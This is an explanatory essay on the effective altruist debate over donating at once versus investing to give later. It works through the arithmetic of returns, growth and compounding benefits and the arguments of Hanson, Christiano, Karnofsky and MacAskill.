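# Giving Now or Giving Later: The Effective Altruist Debate Before Patient Philanthropy

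## The question and the arithmetic behind it

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find which ways of helping others do the most good for the resources spent. Between about 2008 and 2018 its members argued, mostly in blog posts, over whether a donor does more good by giving money away at once or by investing it and giving a larger sum later. Small donors and foundations both face this question every year. When the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) surveyed the debate in *When should an effective altruist donate?*, Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, was granting over $200 million a year out of potential assets of $11 billion, leaving most of the money for later years.

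A donor with $10,000 can give it today to the best charity she knows, or invest it in a fund that tracks the stock market and give away the balance in 50 years. In *Should you wait to make a difference?*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours compares this choice with one between working for an effective charity next year and going to graduate school first. MacAskill points out that people react very differently to such cases. Few object when an altruistic 18-year-old spends four years at university before helping anybody, or when Harvard keeps its endowment. But a private donor who invests her donations for decades seems odd, and one who takes out a loan to give more now may seem a fanatic. MacAskill suspects that people are biased towards whatever each group already does.

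The real return, r, is the yearly rate at which invested money grows after inflation. In *Giving now vs. later* (2013), Paul Christiano, whose posts shaped much of the debate, put it at about 5% for shares. American shares returned about 7% over the past century, though MacAskill thinks investors should expect less from now on. The growth rate, g, is the yearly rate at which the economy's output grows after inflation. MacAskill uses 2.25% for the world as a whole, and a reader replying to Christiano put it at around 3%. A giving opportunity is a particular use of donated money, judged by how much good each dollar does.

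Value drift is a change in the aims of a donor, or of her successors, that diverts money from its original purpose. A donor-advised fund offers partial protection. The donor pays irrevocably into an account at a charity, gets tax relief immediately, and recommends grants later. The fund can pay only registered charities, so she cannot spend the money on herself, but she can still come to prefer a worse charity. Christiano reported typical fees of about 0.6% a year on top of ordinary management costs. At a 5% annual return, those fees would reduce the value of $10,000 after 50 years from about $114,700 to about $86,100.

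### When waiting wins

Let V₀ be the good done by a dollar given today, and V_T the good done by a dollar given T years from now. A donor who invests a dollar at an annual return of r will have (1+r)^T dollars after T years, so giving later does (1+r)^T × V_T of good for each dollar she started with.

Today's gift starts with V₀, but its effects go on. A child who survives malaria may grow up, earn a living and help others. Let c be the yearly rate at which good already done compounds in this way. After T years today's gift has come to V₀ × (1+c)^T, and waiting wins when

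(1+r)^T × V_T > V₀ × (1+c)^T

The comparison gives equal weight to equal benefits whenever they occur. Most moral philosophers accept that, and MacAskill defends it with the example of a bomb hidden in some woods. Setting it to kill a not-yet-born child in a hundred years seems no less wrong than setting it to kill a child next week. A donor who believes she owes more to people now alive would have to lower V_T.

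With r at 5%, c at 3% and a wait of 50 years, the $10,000 grows to about $114,700, while the effects of giving at once grow to the equivalent of about $43,800. If a dollar still does as much good in 50 years as it does today, waiting does about 2.6 times as much good as giving now. The two choices do equal good only if a dollar then does 38% of the good it does now, a fall of about 1.9% a year.

That yearly figure does not depend on the length of the wait. Taking the T-th root of both sides shows that waiting wins as long as the good a dollar does falls each year by less than 1 − (1+c)/(1+r), which for small rates is close to r − c. A longer wait raises the stakes without changing the winner, provided the rates hold steady. Other rates from the debate move the break-even point a good deal:

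| Real return (r) | Rate at which good compounds (c) | $10,000 invested for 50 years | Effects of $10,000 given today, after 50 years | Waiting wins if the good a dollar does... |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | $114,700 | $43,800 | falls by less than 1.9% a year |
| 5% | 2.25% | $114,700 | $30,400 | falls by less than 2.6% a year |
| 7% | 2.25% | $294,600 | $30,400 | falls by less than 4.4% a year |
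| 5% | 0% | $114,700 | $10,000 | falls by less than 4.8% a year |
| 1% | 3% | $16,400 | $43,800 | rises by more than 2.0% a year |

The row with c at zero fits causes such as rescuing farm animals or protecting species, where MacAskill thinks the good done may not compound at all. The last row resembles the objection of the reader who replied to Christiano that money in a bank earns 1 or 2% at best, less than the growth rate of the world economy.

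If giving now is better than waiting, the condition also seems to imply that the donor should borrow to give more. A reader called Steve put this to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, in the comments on GiveWell's *Give now or give later?* (2011). Steve reasoned that she should take out a massive loan, donate it, and repay it with the money she would have given in later years. Another reader, Ian Turner, replied that people can rarely borrow at the rate they earn on savings. If the return on charity lies between the two rates, the donor should give everything she has and borrow nothing.

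### What the condition leaves open

The inequality only sets out what to compare, so people who accept it can still disagree about every term. They can dispute whether investments grow faster than the benefits of good deeds, whether giving opportunities are improving or disappearing, how much better donors will choose once they have learned more, and whether the saved money will be spent as the donor intended.

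The dispute about growth is over r and c. Karnofsky guessed that helping people has a higher return than saving, while Christiano held that the effects of a gift eventually grow only as fast as the economy.

Opportunities and learning both affect V_T. As the world gets richer, the people a donor might help become less badly off, and other donors fund the cheapest remedies first. But inventions also create new opportunities. MacAskill's example is the gene drive, a genetic technique that might eradicate malaria cheaply if it proves safe. He guesses that opportunities are getting worse overall, but the trend varies by cause. The number of people in extreme poverty fell from 1.9 billion to about 1 billion between 1990 and 2011, while the number of animals raised for food in the United States rose from 1.8 billion in 1960 to 9.2 billion in 2015.

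The risk that the money never reaches its purpose effectively lowers r. If there is a 2% chance each year that a lawsuit, a careless trustee or value drift diverts the whole fund, a 5% return falls to an expected 2.9%, which removes the case for waiting in the worked example.

MacAskill thinks investment growth may well be the least important consideration, though it gets the most attention. Over thirty years, a gift grows 4.3 times at 5% and about 7.5 times at 7%. Differences between giving opportunities can be far larger. He cites an estimate that saving a life costs $3,500 with bednets, against about $7 million for the marginal life that the US government saves at home, a gap of 2,000 to one. A donor who learns of such a gap, or who changes her mind about whose lives count, increases the good her gift does by more than investment returns could. This is a good reason to take learning seriously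 but a weaker reason to expect another discovery of that size, and MacAskill admits that the odds are hard to know.

MacAskill also shows that waiting can do more good than giving now, even while opportunities get worse on average. In his toy model, the best opportunity today does 1 unit of good per dollar. Each year there is a 10% chance that a new one worth 2 units turns up, and otherwise the best available gets 20% worse. A donor who holds her money and funds the new opportunity when it appears, a strategy he calls "watch then pounce", has a 52% chance of finding one within seven years. Her expected result is 0.52 × 2, or 1.04 units per dollar, slightly better than giving at once. This calculation leaves out interest and the good she could still do if nothing turned up. Including the latter would raise the figure to about 1.14. However, the probabilities are invented, and the advantage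 disappears if better opportunities are rare enough.

### Moller and Valentini

Two philosophers had reached the problem from the ethics of aid. Moller (2006), in *Should we let people starve – for now?*, built the case for delay from five assumptions:

- future lives count as much as present ones;
- there will be people in poor countries whom aid can save for the foreseeable future;
- the real cost of saving them will fall;
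- there are ways to increase wealth over time;
- delay often benefits the donor too.

The first two assumptions, together with either the third or the fourth, imply that a donor who gives now lets more people die later. In the terms used above, falling costs raise V_T and increasing wealth is a positive r. The fifth assumption adds the uncomfortable implication that a donor with a million dollars could save more lives by buying a mansion that gains value, living in it for 30 years and leaving the proceeds to charity than by giving at once.

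The argument does not depend on a duty to maximise the good. A Kantian who means to give $100 to strangers has no more reason to give it at an inefficient time than to an inefficient charity, unless she owes present strangers something that she does not owe future ones. Moller also saw that people saved today make the next generation better off, which is the effect that c measures, but he treated this as an uncertain additional loss from delay. He set out to explain the argument and expressly declined to vindicate it. He conjectured that people really resist it because those dying now seem the more urgent case and because it seems cruel to sit in the mansion meanwhile.

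The title of Laura Valentini's 2011 article, *On the duty to withhold global aid now to save more lives*, presents the conclusion as a possible obligation. She began from the common conviction that giving aid is among the most important moral imperatives of the time, and a duty to withhold it conflicts directly with that conviction. MacAskill reads both philosophers as finding the case for delay counterintuitive.

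### Why not wait forever?

If waiting a year to give is better this year, the same may be true next year and the year after. The money would then grow forever and help nobody. Ron Noble raised this problem as the Keeler–Cretin paradox in a comment on GiveWell's 2011 post.

The name comes from health economics. Keeler and Cretin (1983), in *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects*, considered analysts who discount future costs but count future lives in full. Suppose a programme costs $1 million and saves 100 lives, at $10,000 each. If it is delayed by a year and costs are discounted at 5%, saving the same number takes only about $952,000 in today's money, or $9,520 each. Each further year of delay lowers the cost per life again, unless the power to save lives fades quickly. Keeler and Cretin took this as a reason to discount lives and money at the same rate. Many health economists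 do so, though some think the paradox has little practical significance, according to the overview *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years* (2026). A donor who holds that a later life counts as much as an earlier one cannot resolve the paradox this way.

Karnofsky answered Noble that there is no paradox if saving lives earns a return of its own. That is right only if this return is at least as high as the market's. If good deeds compound at 3% (c) and the market returns 5% (r), the regress continues.

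The case for waiting does not hold forever, because its condition must be met every year and will eventually fail. Moller expected that the world might prevent most easily preventable deaths within a few centuries, leaving too few people for a very late gift to save. He added that a will naming UNICEF is fairly safe, but a trust due to pay out in a thousand years may reach no one. Christiano expected returns and growth rates to meet in the very long run. They must, because no investor can outgrow the economy forever. In the worked example, the fund grows about 1.9% a year faster than the economy, so after roughly 1,200 years the original $10,000 would equal the world's yearly output.

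Plant (2017), in *The Philanthropist's Paradox*, set such practical limits aside and found that donors would stop waiting only when their fund could solve all the world's problems or the end of the universe was approaching. He also found a worse version of the paradox for donors who care only about people alive when they decide. Each time they review the decision, a new generation is alive, so they postpone again, and the money eventually goes to people they gave no weight at the start. They can bind themselves to a date in advance, but will regret doing so when it arrives.

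These answers refute the case for waiting forever, but they are much weaker objections to a delay of 30 or 50 years, which is what most of the participants were arguing about.

### Who argued when

The economist Robin Hanson had written by 2008 that investment makes people in the far future very easy to help. *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* (2013) opens by quoting this remark. Hanson often pointed to Benjamin Franklin, who left money to two cities for 200 years. Karnofsky's post for GiveWell followed in December 2011.

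The debate was busiest in 2013. Christiano published *Giving now vs. later* on 12 March. In April, Hanson restated his case in *If More Now, Less Later* after speaking alongside GiveWell's Elie Hassenfeld at Berkeley. Christiano followed with *The best reason to give later* on 10 June, and Julia Wise posted *Giving now vs. later: a summary* on 23 July.

*Give now or later*, which Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ben Todd wrote for 80,000 Hours in 2015, set out a framework for deciding when to give. That year Karnofsky also considered how fast Good Ventures should spend. In December, Wiblin (2015) used Christiano's point in *An under-appreciated observation about giving now vs later* to challenge GiveWell staff who were giving that year.

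At the end of the period, on 1 October 2018, the economist Philip Trammell argued in *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* that market returns partly reflect investors' impatience, so a patient donor gains by waiting. His later papers developed the idea into a formal theory of patient philanthropy.

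## The case for investing first: Hanson and Christiano on returns

In his 2008 remark about the distant future, Hanson wrote that a 2% annual return multiplies money by a googol (10^100) over 12,000 years, even after allowing for only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the beneficiaries exist and get the money. His arithmetic is correct, since growth of 2% for 12,000 years multiplies a fund about 1.6 × 10^103 times, and dividing by 1,000 leaves 1.6 × 10^100. Hanson meant this partly as a challenge. In the passage that *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* quotes, he doubted that anyone who is not eager to invest this way cares about far-future people at all, and suspected that people want to control the future more than enrich it.

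Readers of that post disputed Hanson's 1 in 1,000 chance of survival, which is equivalent to a yearly risk of about 0.06%. A fund faces some risk of theft, war or confiscation every year. One reader calculated that with a 0.01% yearly chance of total loss, the fund has about a 30% chance of lasting 12,000 years, and with a 1% yearly chance only about 4 in 10^53. Even at 1%, the expected multiple is still about 7 × 10^50, because the fund grows by 2% a year. Expected value shrinks only if the yearly risk exceeds about 2%. Another reader cited an estimate that 99% of organisations die within a century, or about 4.5% a year, which would reduce the expected value to practically nothing. A defender replied that nobody knows the true risk, and that nearly all the expected value comes from possible futures in which it is very low.

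The growth rate is harder to defend than the odds. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so no economy could pay out a googol dollars at today's prices. Growth of 2% must stop long before the fund reaches that size. Another reader pointed out that $1,000 will remain a tiny share of world output, however long the donor waits, unless the fund grows faster than the world economy.

### Have returns exceeded growth?

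Hanson said in a talk at Berkeley in April 2013 that real investment returns had been higher than economic growth for 3,000 years, with no sign of a change. The blogger Scott Alexander attended and reported the talk in *Investment and Inefficient Charity* (2013). Hanson argued that a gift made today grows with the economy while an investment grows at the higher market rate, so a donor should invest and give the money away shortly before death. He saw possible gains from waiting even longer, but wrote in *If More Now, Less Later* that this brings more tax problems and makes it harder to ensure that others spend the money as the donor wished.

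For most of those 3,000 years the economy barely grew, so almost any positive return would have beaten growth. The period since industrialisation is a better test. Òscar Jordà and colleagues (2019), in *The Rate of Return on Everything, 1870–2015*, collected returns for 16 advanced economies. Shares and housing each earned about 7% a year after inflation, government bonds about 2.5% and short-term government bills about 1%, while the economies grew by roughly 3%. Hanson's claim therefore holds for shares and housing but not for safe debt. Quiggin (2007), in *Discounting the future, yet again*, had likewise put the average rate on high-grade bonds at only 1 or 2%, far below the return on shares.

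These averages probably overstate what investors can expect, because the 16 countries are all rich today and the sample leaves out markets that revolutions wiped out, such as Russia's. Kaufman (2013), in *What Rate of Return Should You Expect?*, objected to the 7% figure that donors were using, partly because it came from the unusually successful United States. He preferred a forecast by the financial economists Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, who expected global investors to earn at most 3.5% a year on shares over the next 20 to 30 years, and 2% on an equal mix of shares and government bonds. Over 60 years, money grows to about 60 times its original value at 7%, but only about 8 times at 3.5%.

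The economist Tyler Cowen had already doubted the general claim in *The magic of compound interest?* (2011), writing that the real rate of return may or may not exceed economic growth in the long run. A fund could therefore be enormous in the 29th century and still be small relative to the economy.

Economic theory offers no guarantee either way. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) summarise the standard account in the Ramsey rule:

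r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future (including for the chance of dying), and σ reflects how strongly they want to even out their consumption over time. If growth is 3% and ρ is 1%, a σ of 1 gives an interest rate of 4%, above growth, while a σ of 0.5 gives 2.5%, below it. Even the link between growth and interest rates is disputed. Chow and colleagues find that higher growth expectations raise long-term real rates, but Cowen (2024), in *Cowen's Third Law, illustrated*, quotes Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing, who do not find productivity a convincing driver of real rates over long periods.

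Cowen added that when the risk of catastrophe is significant, long-term savers earn a higher premium, so their money compounds faster and they end up ruling the world if it survives. But if everything has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, investors may demand only an extra percentage point or so in return. The donor collects this premium only if the world survives, so on average it merely offsets the chance of losing everything.

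Hanson responded to Cowen's post, and a commenter on Wiblin's 2015 post later recalled him answering this kind of doubt by saying that an investor who let business shares accumulate undisturbed in a stable environment really would slowly come to own all the world's wealth. The commenter added that this never happens in practice because owners spend their returns, heirs divide and squander fortunes, and revolutions and inflation destroy them. Assets can therefore earn high returns without any fund having taken over the economy, because few owners have kept reinvesting those returns for long.

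### Is any positive return enough?

A few days after the Berkeley talk, Hanson decided that he had been asking for too much. If charitable needs will be as strong in the future as today, he now argued in *If More Now, Less Later*, real returns need only be positive. He reasoned from the behaviour of people who save:

1. Someone who saves a dollar gives up spending it now in order to have more money later.
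2. Spending it could also have helped her future self, for instance by paying for medicine or for learning a skill.
3. She must expect the savings to help her future self more than these side effects would. Otherwise she would be giving up something today and ending up worse off later as well.
4. The same holds for charity recipients, unless they save nothing and borrow as much as they can. A donor who invests and gives them the proceeds later therefore does more for their future than one who gives today.

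Hanson concluded that donors face a trade-off between helping people today and helping people later. A donor who cares equally about both groups, and expects their needs to be equal, should choose the option that provides the larger sum.

The third step is sound, but the fourth is too weak to support Hanson's conclusion. A recipient who can save at the market rate can choose to spend or invest a $100 gift herself, so she loses nothing by getting it today. The donor gains nothing by investing it for her unless he can earn a better return or thinks she is too impatient. The case for waiting has to rest on other, equally needy people whom the larger sum could help later.

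A recipient's decision to save also reflects only the benefits she expects for herself. If spending the gift on schooling would benefit her neighbours for decades, she doesn't count that benefit when deciding whether to save. If these wider benefits compound faster than the donor's fund, giving now does more good even though the fund earns a positive return.

Many of the poorest people fall under Hanson's exception, since they have no savings and can borrow only at high rates. If a woman owes $100 at 20% a year, paying off her debt now spares her a debt of $249 in five years. A donor who waits and earns 5% a year will have only $128 to put towards it. Hanson accepted that a donor who wants to help this particular woman might do better to help now, or to lend her money at a rate that benefits them both. But if someone else will be in the same position in five years, the donor can then clear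 $128 of debt instead of $100, so Hanson thought waiting was better. His comparison omits what the first woman does with five years free of interest. Whether that matters depends on how long such gains keep growing, a question Christiano had taken up a month earlier.

Hanson conceded that giving now makes sense if the world is quickly running out of worthy recipients, because people are getting richer, charities are getting more effective, or the present is a time of unusual need or danger. He noted that donors who expect global warming to ruin the world cannot use this argument, since they should expect more need later. He also acknowledged that taxes change the return donors can expect, and that early gifts can teach them to choose later ones better, but he thought they could wait to start learning this way until they were older and would learn faster from experience.

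### Why donors do not wait

Hanson thought few people follow his advice because donors want the social rewards of having given, and someone who waits until just before death has to live without them. Alexander doubted Hanson's mathematics but admitted that the psychology fitted him. He recoiled at the idea of making a single gift at the end of his life because he felt he needed to be a good person before then.

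One donor's introspection is weak evidence about donors in general. A reader of *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* offered a simpler explanation: the argument for investing is mostly Hanson's own, and we can't infer people's motives from their failure to act on an argument they have never heard. Donors may also sincerely distrust their future selves. Even if vanity explains why people give early, giving early could still do more good than investing first.

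### Good deeds that earn interest

In a 2011 post for GiveWell, Karnofsky objected that giving also earns a return, an "interest rate on empowering people", which he guessed was higher than the rate a saver earns. Both rates exist because a person with more resources today can produce more tomorrow. But markets pay savers for providing resources, and they don't pay donors. Savers therefore compete for the profitable uses of money, while many uses that would help people without repaying anyone probably go unfunded. Karnofsky thought this especially likely at the low interest rates of the time.

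In March 2013, Christiano accepted that there was good reason to expect a high return in the first years after a gift. He assumed that the world's poorest people earn upwards of 20% on extra money, compared with about 5% for shares. But he argued that no gift keeps growing at such a rate. A family that gets out of debt may start a business, and the wages and taxes it pays support many other people's activities. As the benefits spread, they come to resemble a small slice of everything the economy does, and from then on they grow only as fast as the economy.

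A gift made later gets the same burst of fast growth, so the initial 20% doesn't affect the comparison. By waiting a year, the donor gains a year of market returns and loses the gift's final year of growth, which would have been at the economy's rate.

In the case of the woman with the 20% loan, suppose that the value of any debt relief grows at 20% a year for five years and 3% a year after that. A gift of $100 now is worth $249 after five years and $288 after ten. If the donor instead invests the $100 at 5% and gives the resulting $128 to another borrower in year five, that gift is worth $318 by year ten. The later gift is then worth about 10% more, and it stays ahead because both gifts grow at 3% from that point.

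Christiano used the term multiplier for the extra value that a well-placed gift gains before its growth slows to the economy's rate. If a gift grows 5% a year faster than the economy for 15 years, its multiplier is 1.05^15, or about 2.1. He saw no general reason to expect multipliers to decline steadily. His rule was to give now only if the multiplier is falling faster than r − g, the gap between the real return and the growth rate. He put this gap at 1 to 2%. He doubted that donors had found many causes that met the condition, and was sure that development aid did not.

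At a gap of 1.5%, giving now wins only if the multiplier halves in less than about 46 years. The rule is very sensitive to the assumed return, as the following figures for an economy growing at 3% show:

| Investment | Real return (r) | r − g | Giving now wins if the multiplier... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares or housing, 1870–2015 average (Jordà and colleagues) | 7% | 4% | halves in under 17 years |
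| Shares, Christiano's figure | 5% | 2% | halves in under 35 years |
| Shares, the forecast that Kaufman cites | 3.5% | 0.5% | halves in under 139 years |
| Half shares, half government bonds, same forecast | 2% | −1% | does not double within 69 years |

A reader replied to Christiano that a bank account usually earns less than the growth rate, and the last row shows why this matters. Christiano had written loosely of money in his bank account, and the reader was right about money actually kept there. Christiano's argument needs shares, which earn more because they are risky. A small donor can tolerate that risk better than a family saving for retirement, since her gift is a tiny part of what a cause receives. But share prices tend to fall in economic crises, when many recipients need help most.

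### What can outgrow the economy?

Christiano also gave a test for whether a class of investments can outgrow the economy indefinitely. The return, multiplied by the fraction of the proceeds reinvested in the same class, has to exceed the economy's growth rate.

Suppose education returns 20% a year, and a tenth of the benefits go back into education. Then the amount invested in education grows at only 2% a year, less than an economy growing at 3%. The other benefits are real, but they go to people who spend them on other things. To outgrow the economy, education would have to get back more than 15% of its returns, which is hard for anything so specialised. A very broad class of investment, such as the whole American economy, gets back most of its returns but can hardly earn much more than the market.

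A financial investor earning 5% passes because she can reinvest everything, moving it each year to whatever seems most promising. She would fail if she spent more than two-fifths of her returns. Christiano thought that supporting people who share the donor's values might also pass, if those people also sought high returns.

A reader of Wiblin's post objected that investments, like good deeds, cannot outgrow the economy forever. That is true, but the returns on good deeds usually slow down sooner. Investors keep control of their returns and can go on seeking above-average uses for them for decades, whereas donors usually lose control as soon as they give.

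Wiblin restated Christiano's argument with a gift that grows by 20% in its first year, falling two points a year to 4% in the ninth, and then by 3% a year. Money invested at 5% takes about 40 years to catch up. The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that this compares giving with never giving, because the invested money never gets the gift's fast early growth. A donor who waits one year and then gives is ahead of one who gave at once after nine years. For someone who looks only at the total after 40 years, the best plan is to invest for 32 years and then give. By my calculation from Wiblin's rates, $100 then becomes about $1,258, against $687 for giving at once.

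But the advantage of waiting disappears if giving opportunities get worse by 2% a year, which Wiblin thought was possible for global poverty.

### Alexander's estimate

Alexander tried to refute Hanson with a rough calculation and got the opposite result. In *Investment and Inefficient Charity* he imagined giving $10,000 to Ethiopia, either in 2013 or at his death 50 years later. He assumed the effects of the earlier gift would grow with the Ethiopian economy at 5% a year, reaching about $115,000. He raised this to $150,000 because more than one generation would benefit along the way. If he instead invested the money at 7%, he would have about $300,000 to give at his death.

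He then allowed for the possibility that the world might end, or no longer need charity, before the payout. In that case the saver achieves nothing, and the loss is whatever an immediate gift would have achieved by then. Alexander put it at $15,000 if the end comes after 10 years, $25,000 after 20, $45,000 after 30, $70,000 after 40 and $150,000 just before the payout, or about $60,000 on average. If the payout goes ahead, saving gains $150,000. With p as the chance that it does not, the two choices are equal when

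p × $60,000 = (1 − p) × $150,000

which gives a p of about 71%. Saving wins unless the donor thinks such an event more than about 70% likely within 50 years.

This result depends almost entirely on the 7% return. At 6%, the fund reaches $184,000 and the threshold falls to about 36%. At 5%, it reaches $115,000, so giving now comes out $35,000 ahead even with no risk of catastrophe. Without Alexander's upward adjustment, the two would tie at 5%, and any risk of catastrophe would favour giving now. At the 3.5% that Kaufman considered realistic, the fund reaches $56,000.

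Christiano's argument suggests that Alexander may have undervalued saving. Alexander assumed that the early gift would grow at Ethiopia's fast rate for the full 50 years, and that the later gift wouldn't grow at all after the payout. Saving looks better if the early gift's effects soon spread and their growth slows to 3%, or if the later gift also grows quickly for a while. Alexander freely admitted that his estimate had many problems.

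Alexander expected a technological singularity within about a century. This is a hypothetical point at which technology changes fast enough to transform the world completely. If it goes badly and kills everyone, the saver loses the chance to give. If it goes well, people will probably no longer need malaria nets. Both outcomes count towards p. If the singularity is equally likely in every year of the century, there is a 50% chance that it comes before the payout, which is too low to make giving now the better choice at a 7% return but high enough at 6%.

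His remaining point, which the calculation leaves out, is that influencing how a singularity goes might be an exceptionally valuable use of money that is available now and gone in 50 years. A donor who believes this is choosing between different uses of the money, not just between two dates for the same gift to Ethiopia, and a larger fund in 2063 would come too late to use that opportunity.

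## The case for giving now, and the dispute over learning

The argument over returns assumes a donor who already knows what to fund and only has to choose when, but in his 2011 post for GiveWell, Karnofsky considered a donor who is still finding out. He favoured giving a set percentage of income every year, partly because a donor with her own money at stake thinks harder about where it should go and what results to expect. He also worried that putting off substantial giving for long would give him an excuse never to give.

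Regular gifts also help charities. Most people give about the same amount each year and charities plan around this, so a donor who suddenly gives less misleads them unless she explains why. A reader, Brian Slesinsky, objected that GiveWell's recommendations change every year, which makes its followers' gifts unpredictable for any one charity. Karnofsky replied that these donors act together as one large funder, and GiveWell can tell charities what to expect from them.

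Karnofsky also cited learning in his answer to Steve, the reader who thought that anyone who prefers giving now should borrow and give everything at once. He argued that a donor who gives every year keeps learning, while one who makes a single huge gift learns only once. He allowed exceptions for outstanding opportunities. When GiveWell started in 2007, it urged donors to give a large sum immediately, even if they then gave nothing for a year or two, and he still thought this had been right.

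But donors can build the habit of giving, and learn from it, without giving large sums. A donor who gives 1% of her income and invests another 9% may get most of both benefits.

### Are the best opportunities running out?

Elie Hassenfeld's reply to Hanson at Berkeley in 2013 applies to large sums too. According to *Investment and Inefficient Charity*, he said the world is improving so quickly that donors are running out of good to do. In the 1960s the most cost-effective charity was childhood vaccination. By 2013 about 80% of children were getting vaccines, and the rest were very hard to reach, some because they lived in violent parts of Afghanistan. Iodising salt may once have been the most cost-effective intervention of all, but most regions short of iodine now have iodised salt.

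Alexander thought this was an unexpectedly good answer. But he pointed out that, on his own figures, the good a dollar does would have to halve in 50 years, or fall by 1.4% a year, to cancel the gain from investing. He considered that a lot to assume. The required fall is that large only because he assumed a 7% return.

Hassenfeld's examples show that particular opportunities close, but not that the best one available keeps getting worse, since researchers also find new ones. Some opportunities to fund vaccination also remained open. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) lists a $13.7 million grant for reaching unvaccinated children in one province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

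### Recruiting other donors

The blogger Peter Hurford argued in 2013 that recruiting donors beats any investment. He imagined someone who earns $50,000 a year and gives away 10%, and he assumed that $10,000 of outreach recruits one lifelong member of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give a share of their income. If she invests her $5,000 a year at 5% for 70 years, she will have about $3.2 million, enough to recruit 320 members. If she spends the money on recruiting straight away, she has one recruit after two years. The two then recruit two more, the four recruit another four, and by the end there are about 17 billion donors.

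The model rests on what effective altruists call the haste consideration. Someone who persuades one other person to do as much good as she would have done has already matched her own life's work. The sooner she persuades that person, the more time that person has to persuade others.

Hurford called the figure of 17 billion implausible, since it exceeds the number of people alive. The figure comes entirely from the constant doubling. Doubling every two years means growth of 41% a year, and 34 doublings turn one member into 17 billion. Seventy years would allow 35 doublings, which would produce 34 billion members. The model assumes that the last recruit costs no more than the first and that nobody drops out.

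A more modest version of the argument survives these objections. With doubling, membership passes 320 within 17 years. If growth stopped at about 1,000 members, after 20 years, they would together still give some $5 million a year for the remaining 50 years, far more than the investor's $3.2 million.

This assumes that none of them would have joined anyway. Suppose instead that a movement of 400 will keep doubling until it reaches 10,000, whatever the donor does. One extra recruit today then brings it to full size only about two and a half days sooner. At full size its members give $50 million a year, so those days are worth about $360,000, against a cost of $10,000. If the movement will stop at 500 members, the same recruit is worth only about $18,000. Early recruiting is therefore much more valuable for a small movement with a lot of room to grow than for one near its limit. Hurford expected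 diminishing returns and planned to reconsider when they set in.

Another of his reasons for giving now concerned persuasion. Friends can see whether someone donates in December, but they can't check for decades whether someone keeps a promise to give at death. Even if saving were privately better, he would publicly encourage people to give now.

### Christiano's case for waiting to learn

In his second post, of June 2013, Christiano said that donors would probably soon know of far better opportunities, and that this was a much more compelling reason to save than rates of return. Researchers had rigorously assessed only a tiny fraction of the possible ways to do good. Political advocacy and efforts to steer technology might achieve far more than proven health programmes, but nobody yet knew which of these projects were worth funding. Where researchers had compared options carefully, they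 had found large gaps between the best and worst, and he expected similar gaps elsewhere.

He wrote that if a donor expects to find a charity ten times as effective in ten years, giving now is only marginally better than wasting the money. A tenfold improvement over ten years equals a return of 26% a year, which is far larger than any plausible gap between r and g.

His evidence was that effective altruists' best guesses had already improved, probably several times over. But the record was short, and some of the improvement may have been optimism that later research would correct. In GiveWell's *Staff members' personal donations* (December 2013), Karnofsky wrote that GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates had generally become more pessimistic with further work.

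Christiano took two objections seriously. The first was that effective altruism would lose credibility if its members stopped giving. Actual donations show outsiders that the members are serious, and charities will open their books to an adviser that directs $10 million a year but not to one that directs $100,000. New charities also need to see that someone will fund them. He thought these benefits often outweighed the direct good the gifts did, but that donors could get many of them more cheaply by publicly setting money aside.

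The second objection was that learning depends on giving. Christiano agreed that if everyone stopped giving, most learning would stop. But he thought a small share of activities, including much of GiveWell's research, produced most of the knowledge. Buying more bednets through the Against Malaria Foundation taught donors little in itself. He therefore wanted to keep funding research and delay most other giving.

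He had found two plausible cases in which a direct gift might be too valuable to delay:

- **Movement building.** Outreach could bring a small movement to its full size sooner and supply people and money for further research. He worried that a movement might let its intellectual standards slip as it grew, or attract few strong researchers.
- **Research on the effects of AI.** He thought machine intelligence would very likely arrive within a few centuries, with a modest chance of a surprise much sooner. Early work, such as that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, might influence how it went.

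Even here, he thought most of the value came from learning. A larger movement could investigate more, and strategic research on AI would show whether the subject deserved much more money.

### Shared funds and value drift

The savings Christiano had in mind would sit in donor-advised funds linked to the movement. He suggested three ways to run them:

1. An organisation such as GiveWell controls the fund and chooses the grants.
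2. The organisation supervises the fund. Donors choose the grants, under moderate pressure to pick charities with good evidence behind them.
3. Donors control their own funds, register them publicly as part of the movement, and make small grants from time to time to show what interests them.

An ordinary donor-advised fund still lets a donor turn to worse charities as her values change. The first design removes that danger, but the organisation's own aims may drift instead. The second relies on social pressure, which weakens if the donor leaves the movement. The third protects her original purpose least. Hurford did not want such protection, because he preferred to act as his future self would want, even if that self turned out less altruistic.

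Christiano saw a further weakness in all three. Charities raise money for the next few years, so a fund that may not pay out for decades gives people little reason to start a charity. He thought small regular grants would help only somewhat.

### The exchange of September 2013

The two sides debated the question in Giving What We Can's *Part II* (2013), an interview published on 8 September. Robert Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether there was at least a 50% chance that GiveWell would find something twice as good as malaria work within five years. Karnofsky thought so, though he worried about being overconfident. If a donor can still fund malaria work when nothing better turns up, those odds make a dollar given five years later do 1.5 times as much good on average, equivalent to an extra 8% a year.

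Wiblin was holding on to his money for this reason. Karnofsky, who was not, replied that if the whole movement reasoned like Wiblin, GiveWell would direct no money, charities would stop talking to it, and it would be unable to find anything better than the Against Malaria Foundation.

Wiblin accepted that some people should be giving now. But he noted that GiveWell might already direct $10 million a year, and doubted that another $100,000 would improve its access enough to justify having less for a better charity later. Karnofsky conceded that the first few million dollars mattered most, but argued that more money always helped and that other donors might copy anyone who held back. He also agreed that foundations should give far less now than they would once they understood enough.

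Christiano then proposed putting a few million dollars into a donor-advised fund for speculative projects instead of sending it to GiveWell's top charities. Karnofsky said he would accept this if it could replace all the donations GiveWell directed. He thought a partial switch would be harder, because few people understand such funds and a simple record of money given is more convincing. Christiano conceded nothing in the interview, though he had acknowledged in June that giving now had significant benefits.

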